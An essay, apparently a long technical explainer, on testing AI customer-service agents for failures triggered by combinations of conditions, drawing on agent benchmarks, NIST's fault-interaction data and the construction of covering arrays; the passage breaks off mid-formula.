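A customer returning boots may write, "Exchange them for a size 42 if you have one, otherwise refund me." The agent has to check the stock before choosing, and remember the refund option while it does. It may issue the refund without checking the stock, or find that size 42 has sold out and end the conversation without issuing the refund. An agent that handles plain exchanges and refunds correctly can still make either mistake.

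Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) identify requests like this as difficult for service agents in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*. They searched the retail and airline tasks from *τ²-Bench* for conflicts between the customer's wishes, the records and the policy. Some conflicts were present in the customer's first message, but more often they appeared later, when the agent looked up a record or the customer changed their mind. The coat and boots are an example of the later kind, because "I'd like to return the boots" sounds routine until the agent finds two charges and a lapsed discount.

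Under their remedy, the model that serves the customer first decides whether a request is simple or complex. For complex requests only, it must recheck its plan before every action that changes a record, such as a refund or a cancellation. The model checks whether the action could block something else the customer wants, and whether it respects earlier instructions that the customer has not withdrawn.

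In all three set-ups that Chen and colleagues tried, this improved reliability on retail tasks with conflicts, but results on the full set of tasks were mixed. In their main set-up, every task that the model marked as complex contained a conflict. They added several safeguards at the same time, including one that blocks actions inconsistent with the records already retrieved, so we cannot credit the improvement to the second look alone. But the safeguards did not add a more capable model, so at least some of the original failures must have come from how the agent approached the task, not from an inability to understand the request.

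### Unfamiliar sequences of actions

Some combinations require actions that the agent seldom performs together. A customer may want to exchange the coat and return the boots from the same order. If the shop's system doesn't allow exchanges once a return is open, the agent has to make the exchange first. Each action is routine, but an agent that has only done one or the other has had no reason to consider which should come first. Chen and colleagues use this case as a warning in the check they added.

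Keren and colleagues built tasks from varied sequences of tool calls, which seem to test such failures directly. The correct solutions to the original airline tasks contained 24 different runs of three consecutive tool calls, while those to the new airline tasks contained 333. Most models did worse on the new set, but by very different amounts. With Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customer, GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 59% on retail tasks but only from 57% to 49% on airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 8 and 13 percentage points in each of the three areas. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 47% on both versions of the retail tasks.

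These falls can't be attributed to unfamiliar combinations, because the new tasks were harder in other ways, including being much longer. A correct solution to an airline task took an average of 2.84 tool calls in the old set and 11.36 in the new one. An agent that got each call right 98% of the time, regardless of earlier calls, would complete 94% of tasks of the old average length and 79% of tasks of the new one, a fall of 15 points from length alone.

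In the last stage of creating the new tasks, Keren and colleagues made the customers vaguer and added misleading records. They measured the effect of this stage separately by testing two agents on airline and retail tasks before and after it. Success rates fell by 36% to 55% of their earlier level. Gemini 3 Flash's total drop from the old task set to the new one was similar, at 53% for airline tasks and 50% for retail.

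The unfamiliar sequences may still have had an effect. Before the last stage, the simulated customers had detailed, step-by-step instructions, which may have made the longer sequences easier to follow. A fair test would compare common and rare sequences of the same length, with equally clear customers and equally tidy records. These results don't include such a test, so it remains uncertain how much an unfamiliar sequence adds to an agent's difficulties.

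### Faults in the surrounding code

The ordinary software an agent relies on can also have interaction failures. Suppose a shop's refund function converts goodwill credits into the customer's currency, but only after the whole order has arrived. If a customer paid in a foreign currency, received a goodwill credit and is still waiting for a parcel, the function may subtract dollars from euros. The agent then passes on a wrong amount it had no reason to doubt. This is the same kind of fault as in the NIST example with pressure and volume.

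Such a fault can look like a mistake by the model. Simpson and colleagues reported that GPT-5.3 answered only 3 of 11 questions about chains of exceptions correctly. They later found that their test program had cut off some responses before the model reached its answer and marked the empty responses as wrong. After they corrected this, the model got 7 of the 11 right. A length limit probably affects complicated cases most, since a model tends to write more about them before answering. A tester who sees an agent fail only on complicated requests should therefore read its tool calls and raw output before blaming its reasoning.

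The same caution applies to the tools an agent calls. Chen and colleagues had to add a safeguard for when the agent chose the wrong tool or gave a tool information in a form it could not use. Code that handles such errors may run very rarely, so an unusual return request could be the first to reach it.

### What is not known about causes inside the model

All of this evidence comes from comparing what models write and do. None of the experiments examined the computation inside a model, so they can describe a failure but not explain why it happens. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited use because, as Simpson and colleagues point out, its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

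Simpson and colleagues suggest a link with earlier research in which transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, did worse as tasks required more steps, even when they could perform each step separately. The *RuleWeaver* results fit that pattern, but the COPAL results fit it less well because requests with two rules were as hard as those with three. A fixed limit of the network also doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.6 improved between March and April. If such a limit exists, it must apply only to chains of more than three exceptions.

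Models may also fail because they sometimes answer before working through the case. In April, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance questions and gave them to GPT-5.4 at two settings. At the default setting, the model did no extended reasoning on any of them and got 19 right. When set to reason briefly, it got all 20 right. The question it missed at the default setting concerned damage that falls into a gap between two parts of the cover, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 also got it wrong. The result is suggestive, but the two settings differed by only one question.

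Liu and colleagues have a related interpretation of the requests that call for a check before an answer, suggesting that models often know the right answer but give it too early. That would explain why the same models do so well on the single-rule versions, but so would a lack of similar combinations in the training data, or a tendency to give most weight to whichever rule matches the customer's main request. If models answer too early, making them reason first should help, whereas a gap in the training data might call for more examples of the particular combination.

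Even where failures disappeared, it is unclear why. Opus 4.6 may have improved because of further training, a change in its default settings or something else in the service that runs it. Without knowing which, a shop cannot tell whether the improvement extends to its own combinations of rules.

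## How many conditions it takes to trigger a failure

A shop can plan its tests without knowing what goes wrong inside a model if it knows roughly how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. If some failures appeared only when all ten factors of a return had particular values, the shop would have to run all 59,049 requests to be sure of finding them. If every failure depended on at most two factors, tests that included all 405 pairs of values would be enough.

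In 1999, NIST began collecting data on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure in conventional software. One or two factors were enough to trigger most of the failures it studied, progressively fewer failures needed three, four or more, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues call this pattern the interaction rule.

### Counting the conditions in a failure report

People got these figures by reading failure reports and counting the conditions each failure required. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven whose controls fail when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, which counts as two conditions.

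Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, counted the conditions that triggered failures in devices that manufacturers recalled between 1983 and 1997. One failure needed a single condition: no alarm sounded when the user set a carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit. Another needed two, with a display that stopped updating if the pump delivered a bolus (a single large dose) while in body-weight mode. The most complicated failure needed four: the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the time on the pump, and the battery was charged.

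Many reports do not show how many conditions it took to trigger the failure. Of 342 recalls, only 109 had enough detail to tell, and many of the others gave the cause only as "software error". In reports on the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, it was not always clear whether a condition was necessary or just happened to be present. The researchers made cautious assumptions in such cases, so some of the highest counts may be too high.

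The table below gives the cumulative percentage of failures that needed at most the number of factors shown, from Kuhn and colleagues' 2010 guide.

| System | Where the failures came from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Products in use | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA scientific database | Development and integration testing | 67 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
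| Browser | Early releases | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | Early releases | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | Products in use | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Errors planted by researchers | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

The first two columns vary widely between systems. Tests of every pair would have caught nearly all the medical device failures but little more than half of the planted errors. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of faults, and consider it insufficient for mission-critical software. So the interaction rule better supports testing three-way to six-way combinations than stopping at pairs.

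Some rows are based on few reports. The 97% in the medical row is 106 of 109 failures. None of the 109 needed more than four factors, but by the 3/n estimate used earlier for order records, up to about 2.8% of such failures still could. The same estimate gives 0.9% for the 329 NASA reports. A larger set covers 3,045 security flaws that let an attacker shut down a service. One factor was enough for 93% of them, two were enough for 99%, and none needed more than three, but this set includes only one kind of failure.

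### From the counts to a set of tests

The counts matter because of an inference that testers draw from them. With a limit of three factors, it goes like this:

1. Every failure needs particular values of at most three factors, and it happens whenever those values occur together, whatever the other factors are.
2. The tests include every triple of values at least once.
3. Some test therefore contains the values that trigger any given failure. This is also true of failures that need only one or two factors, because every single value and every pair is part of some triple.
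4. That test gives a wrong result, and the tester notices.

A tester can cover every triple without guessing which ones are dangerous. The return table has 3,240 triples, and one request contains 120 of them, so covering them all can take far fewer tests than there are triples. The same reasoning works for any other limit t.

Nobody knows in advance the largest number of factors needed to trigger a failure in a given program. Kuhn and colleagues suggested in 2004 that testers look at the history of similar software and add a margin. If a type of application has never needed more than four factors to reveal a failure, testers might test all five-way combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but qualifies this with "within reason" and says the testing isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

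### What the inference assumes

The list of factors has to include whatever causes the failure. Whether the coat and boots raise a question depends on a fourth condition, the price of the coat, as well as on the split shipment, the changed exchange rate and the expired promotion. At rates of $1.15 and $1.08 per euro, the choice of rate decides whether the coat reaches $100 only if it costs between about €87 and €92.60. The return table doesn't include price as a factor, so a tester could combine the other three conditions with a €200 coat and see nothing wrong.

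The NATS shutdown needed six conditions by the company's count, so it fits the interaction rule. But six-way tests would have found it only if someone had thought to list a missing exit point as a factor.

The count also depends on how the tester divides conditions into factors. In the return table, "foreign with a changed rate" is one value. If currency and rate change were separate factors, the same failure would involve one more factor, and tests of a given strength might no longer be guaranteed to include it. *M³-Test* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that alter images and questions together.

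Reducing a continuous quantity, such as a price, to a few classes also assumes that a program that handles one value in a class correctly will handle the others correctly. Splitting the coat's price into the obvious classes, "above the threshold" and "below the threshold", misses the narrow band where the answer depends on the rate.

For conventional programs, testers can partly check these choices by measuring how many of the program's branches the tests execute, as NIST advises. If the tests include every t-way combination and some branch never runs, either that branch needs more than t conditions or the tester chose the factors or values badly.

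Finally, testing catches a failure reliably only if the tester recognises the wrong result and the failure happens every time. A tester who sees a €45 refund won't notice the error unless they know the shop owes €54. An agent that fails on a combination one time in five will usually pass a single test of it. Kuhn and colleagues also excluded software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events, which seriously limits how well their work applies to an agent that holds a conversation.

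### Why a few conditions might be enough

A possible explanation in Kuhn and colleagues' 2010 guide is that few branches in a program depend on many variables. Their figures come from an earlier report on the software of five airborne systems, which contained 7,685 expressions in "if" and "while" statements.

| Variables in the expression | Expressions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,691 | 74.1% |
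| 2 | 1,509 | 19.6% |
| 3 | 344 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 91 | 1.2% |
| 5 or 6 | 31 | 0.4% |
| 7 to 19 | 19 | 0.2% |

This is close to the distribution of the NASA failures, where the cumulative figures were 67%, 93% and 98%. Failures in the other systems usually needed more factors than you would expect from the branches.

One reason may be that branches are often nested. In the NIST example, a program checks the pressure and then, inside that branch, the volume. Each expression contains one variable, but reaching the faulty lines takes two conditions. A count of variables per expression therefore understates how many conditions a path can require. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly with these figures, because the branches came from different software than the failures did. The figures also don't suggest a natural limit of six, since 19 expressions had more than six variables.

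### Failures missing from the records

A failure report exists only if someone noticed the failure, and the researchers could score the report only if someone had also worked out the conditions. Simple failures are more likely to meet both requirements. The 233 vague recall reports may well include harder cases. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) found signs that "Mandelbugs", which are difficult to reproduce because they depend on indirect factors such as timing, need more factors than ordinary bugs. They say combinatorial tests can find Mandelbugs if the indirect factors are present during the test.

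One way to reduce this bias is to include faults that nobody had to find by chance. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) covers 135 faults that appear only under certain settings in 24 open-source C programs. Most came from the programs' repair histories, but 32 came from tools that analyse every configuration of the code at once. Of the 135 faults, 75 depended on one setting, 38 on two, 12 on three, four on four, three on five, two on six and one on seven.

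The overall pattern agrees with NIST's, but the last fault needs seven settings, which exceeds NIST's upper limit of six. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in June 2025, still states that no failure involving more than six factors has been found. Perhaps NIST doesn't count faults in compile-time settings, but it is safer to treat six as the highest number in its own records than as a law. The seven-setting fault was easy to find. It appears when seven options are all off, so one test with everything off would trigger it, and the five-way and six-way test sets of Medeiros and colleagues both caught it.

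A second collection has a larger share of faults that need more than one feature to trigger them. According to *A Variability Fault Localization Approach for Software Product Lines* (2021), 41 of the 98 bugs in the collection needed one feature and the other 57 needed two to five.

Another objection is that simple faults disappear first. Suppose a hypothetical new program has 100 faults, of which 70 are triggered by a particular value of one factor, 20 by a combination of two factors, seven by three and three by four. Each factor has three values, and testers try 50 random requests. Each request has a 1 in 3 chance of triggering a given one-factor fault but only a 1 in 81 chance of triggering a given four-factor fault. After 50 requests, the testers will probably have found all the one-factor and two-factor faults, about six of the three-factor faults, and one or two of the four-factor faults.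 About three faults remain, and more than half involve four factors.

Kuhn and colleagues accept that testing and use have this effect, and Kacker and Kuhn (2016) have built a mathematical model of how faults are distributed by number of factors. The data are less clear. The 2004 comparison found, to the researchers' surprise, that failures in products already in use were easier to trigger than those in software under development. In the later network security data, also from products in use, only 17% of failures needed a single factor, which suggests the opposite. These programs do different jobs, so comparing them can't settle the matter. That would take records from one program over several years. Until such records exist, a team that has already corrected its agent's obvious mistakes should expect the remaining ones to need more factors than the table suggests.

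### Studies that ran every configuration

By running every possible configuration of a program, researchers can find failures without relying on anyone to notice them in use. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) did this in *Test them all, is it worth it?* for JHipster, a tool that generates web applications from a list of options such as database type and login method. They excluded some options, which left 26,256 configurations. Building the test system took two people about four months, and running it took 80 machines four nights.

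Of these configurations, 9,376 (35.7%) failed. The researchers traced all but 242 of the failures to six faults and attributed the rest to the test environment. Five of the faults required a combination of two options, and the sixth required four. The most common fault affected 3,519 configurations and appeared whenever a user combined the database MariaDB with the build tool Gradle.

Halin and colleagues could then check how well smaller test sets would have done. A set of 41 configurations that included every pair found five of the six faults. A set of 126 that included every triple found all six, although it contained the four-way combination only by luck. The 12 configurations that JHipster's developers routinely tested found none. Random samples of 41 and 126 configurations found 4.5 and 5.3 faults on average, so much of the benefit came from trying varied configurations.

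The lack of one-option faults would make sense if developers quickly notice and repair them. But testing every configuration could still miss faults, because the tests executed only 44.5% of the Java code on average, and a build failure can hide a second fault that would have appeared later.

*Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) describes a comparable check that NIST ran on its own rule. NIST ran 36,626 tests of how web browsers handle events such as clicks and key presses, covering every combination of a chosen set of values.

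| Combinations included | Tests | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 702 | 27 |
| Every triple | 1,342 | 27 |
| Every four-way combination | 1,818 | 72 |
| All combinations | 36,626 | 72 |

Four-way testing found all 72 failures with less than 5% of the tests, which strongly supports the method. However, the distribution of failures fits the interaction rule poorly. Going from pairs to triples found nothing new, and then four-way testing found the remaining 45 failures. Several of these may have had the same cause. Still, a tester who saw no improvement from pairs to triples might reasonably have stopped there and missed most of the failures.

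Low-strength tests did well in both studies, but the number of failures did not decline steadily with each added factor. A team can conclude that a few factors are usually enough to cause a failure, but not that its own failures will follow the same pattern.

### Whether the rule should hold for an agent

An agent's tools and the shop's back-end systems are conventional programs, so the evidence applies to them about as well as to other business software. For example, the refund function fails only when a refund involves a foreign currency, a goodwill credit and a parcel still on its way. A tester can also measure which branches of that function the tests execute.

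The language model has no explicit branch for each rule, so neither the check nor NIST's proposed explanation applies to it. The failures in the previous section also suggest that the model often doesn't apply each clause of the policy separately. If it did, the clauses could play the role of branches, because most of them mention only a few conditions, and a model that misread one should fail whenever those conditions held.

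The rule may not hold for a system that weighs many small influences. Suppose a model scores the correct refund 10 points above a wrong one, and that a second charge, a changed exchange rate, a lapsed promotion and an earlier goodwill credit each reduce that lead by 3. Any three of them leave the correct refund 1 point ahead, but all four put it 2 points behind, and the model gets the refund wrong. The failure takes four conditions even though their effects simply add up. If each condition reduced the lead by only 1.2 points, it would take nine. A program with simple branches doesn't usually behave this way.

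Existing measurements are indirect. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's output changed when parts of its input were hidden, and found that a small number of interactions explained most of the change. In two small models, one that rates film reviews and one that matches captions to images, the important interactions were also mostly hierarchical, meaning that when a set of words mattered together, over 80% of the sets made by removing one word mattered too. The paper also cites theoretical work finding that transformers favour functions that combine few inputs at a time. If agents behave the same way, testing pairs of conditions might give some warning of failures that need three. But the experiments measured gradual changes in a score, and as the refund example shows, a score can depend on each condition separately while the final decision changes only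 when many occur together.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) studies accuracy in models that classify images or text. If a model gets 90% of images right when they are blurred and 80% when they are enlarged, and the two effects are independent, it should get 72% right when both apply. Real effects are often not independent, so the paper uses a second model, trained on results with one or two changes, to predict accuracy with three or four. The overall error was below 7%. This suggests that average performance under many changes is largely predictable from tests of a few. But a shop needs to know about particular combinations, and a combination that always fails may hardly affect the average.

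An older test examined the planner that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft and made some decisions independently. According to Kuhn and colleagues, tests covering every pair of conditions found over 80% of the faults that made the planner produce incorrect plans or fail to find one, but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces. The planner was an expert system, not a language model, and nobody counted how many conditions it took to trigger the failures that these tests missed.

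COPAL's nearly equal error rates for two and three rules don't show how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure either, because COPAL counts the rules that apply to a request rather than the conditions the failure requires.

To measure that, a shop could do on a small scale what Halin and colleagues did for JHipster. Combining all the values of six of the ten return factors, with the other four held at ordinary values, gives 729 requests. Running each one ten times would cost about $4,400 at the $0.60 per test assumed earlier, and deciding the right refunds at five minutes each would take about 61 hours. For every request that fails consistently, the tester would change one unusual value at a time back to an ordinary one and look up whether that simpler request also fails. The number of factors is the number of unusual values that must stay for the failure to occur. This would miss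 failures that need seven or more factors, and results from a single agent would be weak evidence about others. A useful distribution would require repeating the test for several models and policies and after each major update, along with records of real mistakes detailed enough to show all the conditions present.

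## How a covering array fits every pair into a few tests

One complete return request contains 45 of the 405 pairs of values, so nine requests could cover them all if no pair appeared twice. Some pairs have to repeat, but 14 requests are enough.

A table of such requests is a covering array. Each column is a factor, each row is a test, and every t-way combination of values appears in at least one row. The number t is the array's strength, which is 2 for pairwise testing.

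### Nine rows for four factors

The first four factors of the return table are shipment, currency, promotion and payment. Testing them in full would take 3^4 = 81 requests, but nine are enough for every pair. Let a and b each run from 0 to 2, and write the row

(a, b, a + b, a + 2b)

keeping only the remainder after division by 3. If a = 1 and b = 2, then a + b is 3, which leaves 0, and a + 2b is 5, which leaves 2, so the row is 1 2 0 2.

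| Row | Codes | Shipment | Currency | Promotion | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 | single | home | none | card |
| 2 | 0 1 1 2 | single | foreign | expired | mixed |
| 3 | 0 2 2 1 | single | foreign, changed rate | active | gift card |
| 4 | 1 0 1 1 | split | home | expired | gift card |
| 5 | 1 1 2 0 | split | foreign | active | card |
| 6 | 1 2 0 2 | split | foreign, changed rate | none | mixed |
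| 7 | 2 0 2 2 | partly delivered | home | active | mixed |
| 8 | 2 1 0 1 | partly delivered | foreign | none | gift card |
| 9 | 2 2 1 0 | partly delivered | foreign, changed rate | expired | card |

Four factors have 6 × 9 = 54 pairs of values. Each row contains six pairs, so nine rows can cover all 54 only if no pair repeats. No pair repeats because the values in any two columns determine a and b, and therefore the whole row. For example, an expired promotion (1) and payment by card (0) appear together only in row 9. Subtracting the third column from the fourth gives b = 0 − 1, which is 2 modulo 3. Subtracting b from the third column then gives a = 1 − 2, which is also 2.

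Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, prints an equivalent array and traces the construction to a theorem from 1938. When the number of values, v, is a prime or a power of a prime, the construction fits v + 1 factors into v² rows. Six factors with five values each therefore need only 25 tests. Six is not a power of a prime, so the construction does not apply to factors with six values. Four such factors need 37 rows instead of 36, according to Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*.

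### What the nine rows leave out

Row 5 has a split shipment and a foreign currency, but its promotion is active. Row 2 has a foreign currency and an expired promotion, but a single shipment. Row 4 has a split shipment and an expired promotion, but the customer paid in the home currency. No row combines a split shipment, a foreign currency and an expired promotion, so an agent that fails only on that combination would pass every test. The tests also omit the coat and boots order, in which the exchange rate had changed.

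The four factors have 4 × 27 = 108 triples. Each row contains four of them, and no triple repeats because no pair does, so the nine rows cover 36 triples, exactly a third of the total.

Covering all 108 triples takes at least 27 rows, because shipment, currency and promotion alone have 27 combinations and each row contains only one of them. A similar formula, (a, b, c, a + b + c mod 3), reaches this minimum when a, b and c take every combination of values from 0 to 2. The values in any three columns determine the fourth, so every triple appears exactly once.

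An arbitrary choice of codes determines which third of the triples a pairwise array includes. If the tester had coded an active promotion as 1 and an expired one as 2, row 5 would combine a split shipment, a foreign currency, an expired promotion and payment by card, which is the combination that was missing. The array would still include every pair, because swapping two labels throughout a column only changes which row a pair is in. But it would no longer include a split shipment in a foreign currency with an active promotion.

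Two such arrays can find different failures, so they are not equivalent for a shop. Mathematicians do treat them as equivalent, as Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) do when counting how many different arrays exist in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*. If the tester assigns the codes at random, any given triple has a 1 in 3 chance of being in the nine rows. A shop that repeats its pairwise tests after each update could reassign the codes at random each time, and after four rounds it would have an 80% chance of having tested that triple. The tests would take no more work to run, but someone would have to decide the right refund for each new request.

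### How the number of rows grows

The argument about 27 combinations applies to any covering array. An array of strength t with v values per factor needs at least v^t rows. When factors have different numbers of values, the number of rows is at least the product of the t largest of those numbers, a bound that also appears in a survey by Charles Colbourn.

With five three-valued factors, nine rows are no longer enough to cover every pair. The exact minimum is 11 rows for five factors, 12 for six or seven, 13 for eight or nine, and 14 for ten, according to Kokkala and colleagues. Thirteen factors need 15 rows, according to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025). Going from ten factors to thirteen multiplies the number of complete requests by 27 but adds only one row to the pairwise array.

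With t and v fixed, the number of rows grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors. A random request contains any given pair with probability 1/9, so on average it contains a ninth of the pairs still missing, and at least one possible request must do that well. If the tester always picks the best request available, at most 405 × (8/9)^N of the 405 pairs for ten factors are missing after N requests. This bound falls below one at N = 51, so 51 requests are enough to cover every pair. The same calculation gives at most 64 rows for twenty factors, which have 1,710 pairs, and at most 76 for forty factors, which have 7,020. Each doubling of the factors adds about 12 rows to the bound. The true minimums are much lower, as the 14 rows for ten factors show, but they also grow slowly.

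Raising the strength adds far more tests than adding factors does, because each step up in strength multiplies the number of tests by about v. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the number of tests is proportional to v^t log n for n factors at strength t. The table below gives the smallest arrays for the ten factors of the return table. The sizes above strength 2 come from Colbourn and colleagues' 2010 table, and someone may have found smaller arrays since. The last two columns use the earlier assumptions of $0.60 to run a test and five minutes to decide the right refund.

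| Strength | Combinations to include | Smallest known array | Proven lower bound | Cost of one run | Time to decide refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | 14 | 14 | $8 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 3,240 | 45 | 39 | $27 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 17,010 | 159 | 117 | $95 | 13 hours |
| 5 | 61,236 | 483 | 324 | $290 | 40 hours |
| 6 | 153,090 | 1,449 | 972 | $869 | 121 hours |

Even six-way testing, the highest strength in NIST's failure records, takes only 2.5% of the 59,049 complete requests.

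In any array that includes every triple of the ten factors, the rows with a single shipment must contain every pair of the other nine factors, which takes at least 13 rows. The same is true of the rows with a split shipment and those with a partly delivered order, so the whole array needs at least 39 rows. Nobody had found one with fewer than 45 by 2010, so the minimum could be anywhere from 39 to 45.

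With 14 factors, the other 13 need at least 15 rows for their pairs, so by this argument an array for triples needs at least 45. Hiess and Kampel report that an array with exactly 45 rows exists, so 45 is the minimum. In 2010, the best array Colbourn and colleagues had for 14 factors used 51 rows, and the previous best used 60. A tester with ten factors can use the 45-row array by deleting any four columns.

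### Building an array one factor at a time

Formulas like the one for the nine rows work only for certain numbers of factors and values, so testers usually leave the job to a program. One common method, in-parameter-order, adds one factor at a time. *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, a set of slides on NIST's website, presents it for pairs, and Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, extended it to combinations of any size. For strength t, IPOG goes like this:

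1. Write one row for every combination of values of the first t factors.
2. Add the next factor as a new column. In each existing row, choose the value that brings in the most combinations still missing.
3. Add new rows for any combinations that are still missing, and leave blank whatever those combinations don't specify.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining factor, using the blanks where they help, and fill any leftover blanks freely.

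For pairs in the return table, step 1 gives the nine combinations of shipment and currency. Well-chosen values of promotion and payment fit into the same nine rows, which produces the array above. The fifth factor, the kind of item, adds 36 pairs, nine with each of the four earlier factors.

Suppose the program works down the nine rows and breaks ties by choosing the value with the lower code. It gives row 1 an ordinary item, row 2 a bundle and row 3 a final-sale item, and each choice adds four new pairs. Each of the next six rows can add at most three. By the end, the rows cover 30 of the 36 pairs, but the new column is a copy of the currency column, so every home-currency row has an ordinary item and none has a bundle.

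All six missing pairs combine a currency with an item. Each row can hold only one such pair, so the program has to add six rows, for a total of 15. The minimum for five factors is 11.

A less greedy choice gives a shorter array. If rows 1, 2 and 4 get an ordinary item, rows 5, 6 and 8 a bundle, and rows 3, 7 and 9 a final-sale item, the nine rows include only 27 of the new pairs. But the remaining nine pairs fit into three extra rows, three pairs per row, for a total of 12 rows. Choosing the best value in each row therefore doesn't guarantee the shortest array. The six extra rows in the first version are still useful, though, because each has three blanks that can supply pairs with factors not yet added.

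The order in which the program adds missing combinations in step 3 also affects the number of tests. The original IPOG adds them in an arbitrary order. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015), in *Improving IPOG’s Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, chose the order more carefully and needed fewer tests for many real systems.

### Building it row by row, or proving it minimal

Other generators build one complete row at a time. They look for a request that contains as many combinations not yet covered as possible, add it to the array and repeat. The 51-row guarantee comes from this procedure, but finding the best request is hard when there are many factors, so practical programs compare a limited number of candidates. The early rows add the most new combinations, which helps a tester who may run out of time partway through. IPOG is more convenient when a shop adds a factor to a finished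 array, because it keeps the existing rows and adds a column to them.

Greedy methods of either kind need far fewer tests than random choice. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues with ten factors of four values each, 151 tests include every triple, while purely random selection would take more than 900.

A third approach is to search for the smallest possible array and prove that nothing smaller exists. *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* notes that finding a minimum set of pairwise tests is in general NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Hiess and Kampel investigated whether 17 rows could include every triple of values from 17 factors with two values each. One computer search took about 12,284 hours, or almost 512 days. Together with some mathematics to cover the remaining cases, it showed that 17 rows are not enough, so the 18-row array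 that mathematicians already had was the smallest possible.

A shop has little reason to seek such certainty. Running an array of 16 rows instead of 14 costs another $1.20 and takes ten more minutes of someone's time. The difference matters more at high strengths, or for agents whose tasks are long and expensive.

Most testers will use a ready-made tool. ACTS, NIST's free tool, uses IPOG. The tester writes a file with the name and values of each factor and sets the strength, and the program lists the tests in words. Kuhn and colleagues use it on software that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. Ten of the 72 possible platforms cover every pair. PICT, a free tool from Microsoft, builds its tests row by row. Leithner, Bombarda and colleagues (2024) compared eight generators on 295 published models and on the kinds of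 constraints each one supports.

Testers can also download finished arrays. Grömping writes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that NIST's library has 21,964 of them, though some are much larger than the smallest known equivalents. Colbourn's tables listed the smallest known sizes, but not the arrays themselves, until 2025, when he retired and his university redesigned its website. Grömping is now writing software that constructs as many of those arrays as possible.

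### Combinations that cannot occur

Some pairs in an array may be impossible in the shop. Suppose the shop always sends an order in one parcel if the customer paid entirely by gift card. Such an order then never has a split shipment and is never partly delivered. These two constraints rule out rows 4 and 8 of the nine-row array.

Deleting the two rows would also remove the five possible pairs that each one contains. Row 4, for example, is the only test with a split shipment and an expired promotion, and the only one with the home currency and a gift card. The remaining seven rows would cover 42 of the 52 pairs that can occur.

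It is better to repair the rows. If the tester changes the payment in rows 4 and 8 to a card, only four possible pairs are missing, all of them involving gift cards. Two new rows supply them:

- single shipment, home currency, expired promotion, gift card
- single shipment, foreign currency, no promotion, gift card

The result has 11 rows, two more than before, even though it covers fewer pairs. No array could have fewer rows. Gift cards must be paired with each of the three currencies, which takes three rows, all with a single shipment. Single shipments must also be paired with the other two kinds of payment, which takes two more rows. Split and partly delivered orders need three rows each, one for every currency.

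A constraint doesn't always add tests. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give an example with four factors and a constraint that forbids one combination of three values. The constraint rules out two of the 36 complete tests but no pairs, and nine tests, the fewest possible, still cover every pair. Under their definition, every row of an array with constraints must satisfy all the constraints, and the array must include every combination that the constraints allow.

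Generators that support constraints check them while building each row. In PICT, the gift card rule takes one line: if the payment is a gift card, the shipment is single. The generator also has to derive what several constraints imply together. If the shop gives goodwill credits only on orders it sends in more than one parcel, then a gift card and a goodwill credit can never occur on the same order, although neither rule mentions both. A generator that did not derive this would keep searching for a test that cannot exist.

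In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied how much harder constraints make finding a minimum array. When every factor has two values and nothing is forbidden, a formula gives the smallest pairwise array, and ten factors need only six tests. Forbidding some pairs makes the problem NP-hard. Serra and colleagues note that testers often handle constraints by patching an array built without them, as in the gift card example. For such cases, they developed the first exact method based on integer programming, a standard technique for optimising whole-number choices, and a faster method that often finds a minimum array too. Their work covers only two-valued factors, so it doesn't apply directly to the return table.

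A constraint should exclude only combinations that cannot happen. A customer can easily ask for a refund on a final-sale item, even though the policy forbids it, and refusing is part of the agent's job. If the tester enters the policy's prohibitions as constraints, the array will leave out exactly the requests that test whether the agent enforces them. Increasing the array's strength will not restore combinations that a mistaken constraint excludes.

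### Higher strength for chosen factors

A shop may suspect some factors more than others. It could test every triple of values among shipment, currency, promotion and payment, since all four affect the refund amount, and only every pair for the other factors. Testers call this mixed or variable strength. The triples need at least 27 rows, and the pairs can fit into those same rows.

Let a, b and c run from 0 to 2 as before, and fill the ten columns with

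(a, b, c, a+b+c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+2b, a+2c, b+2c)

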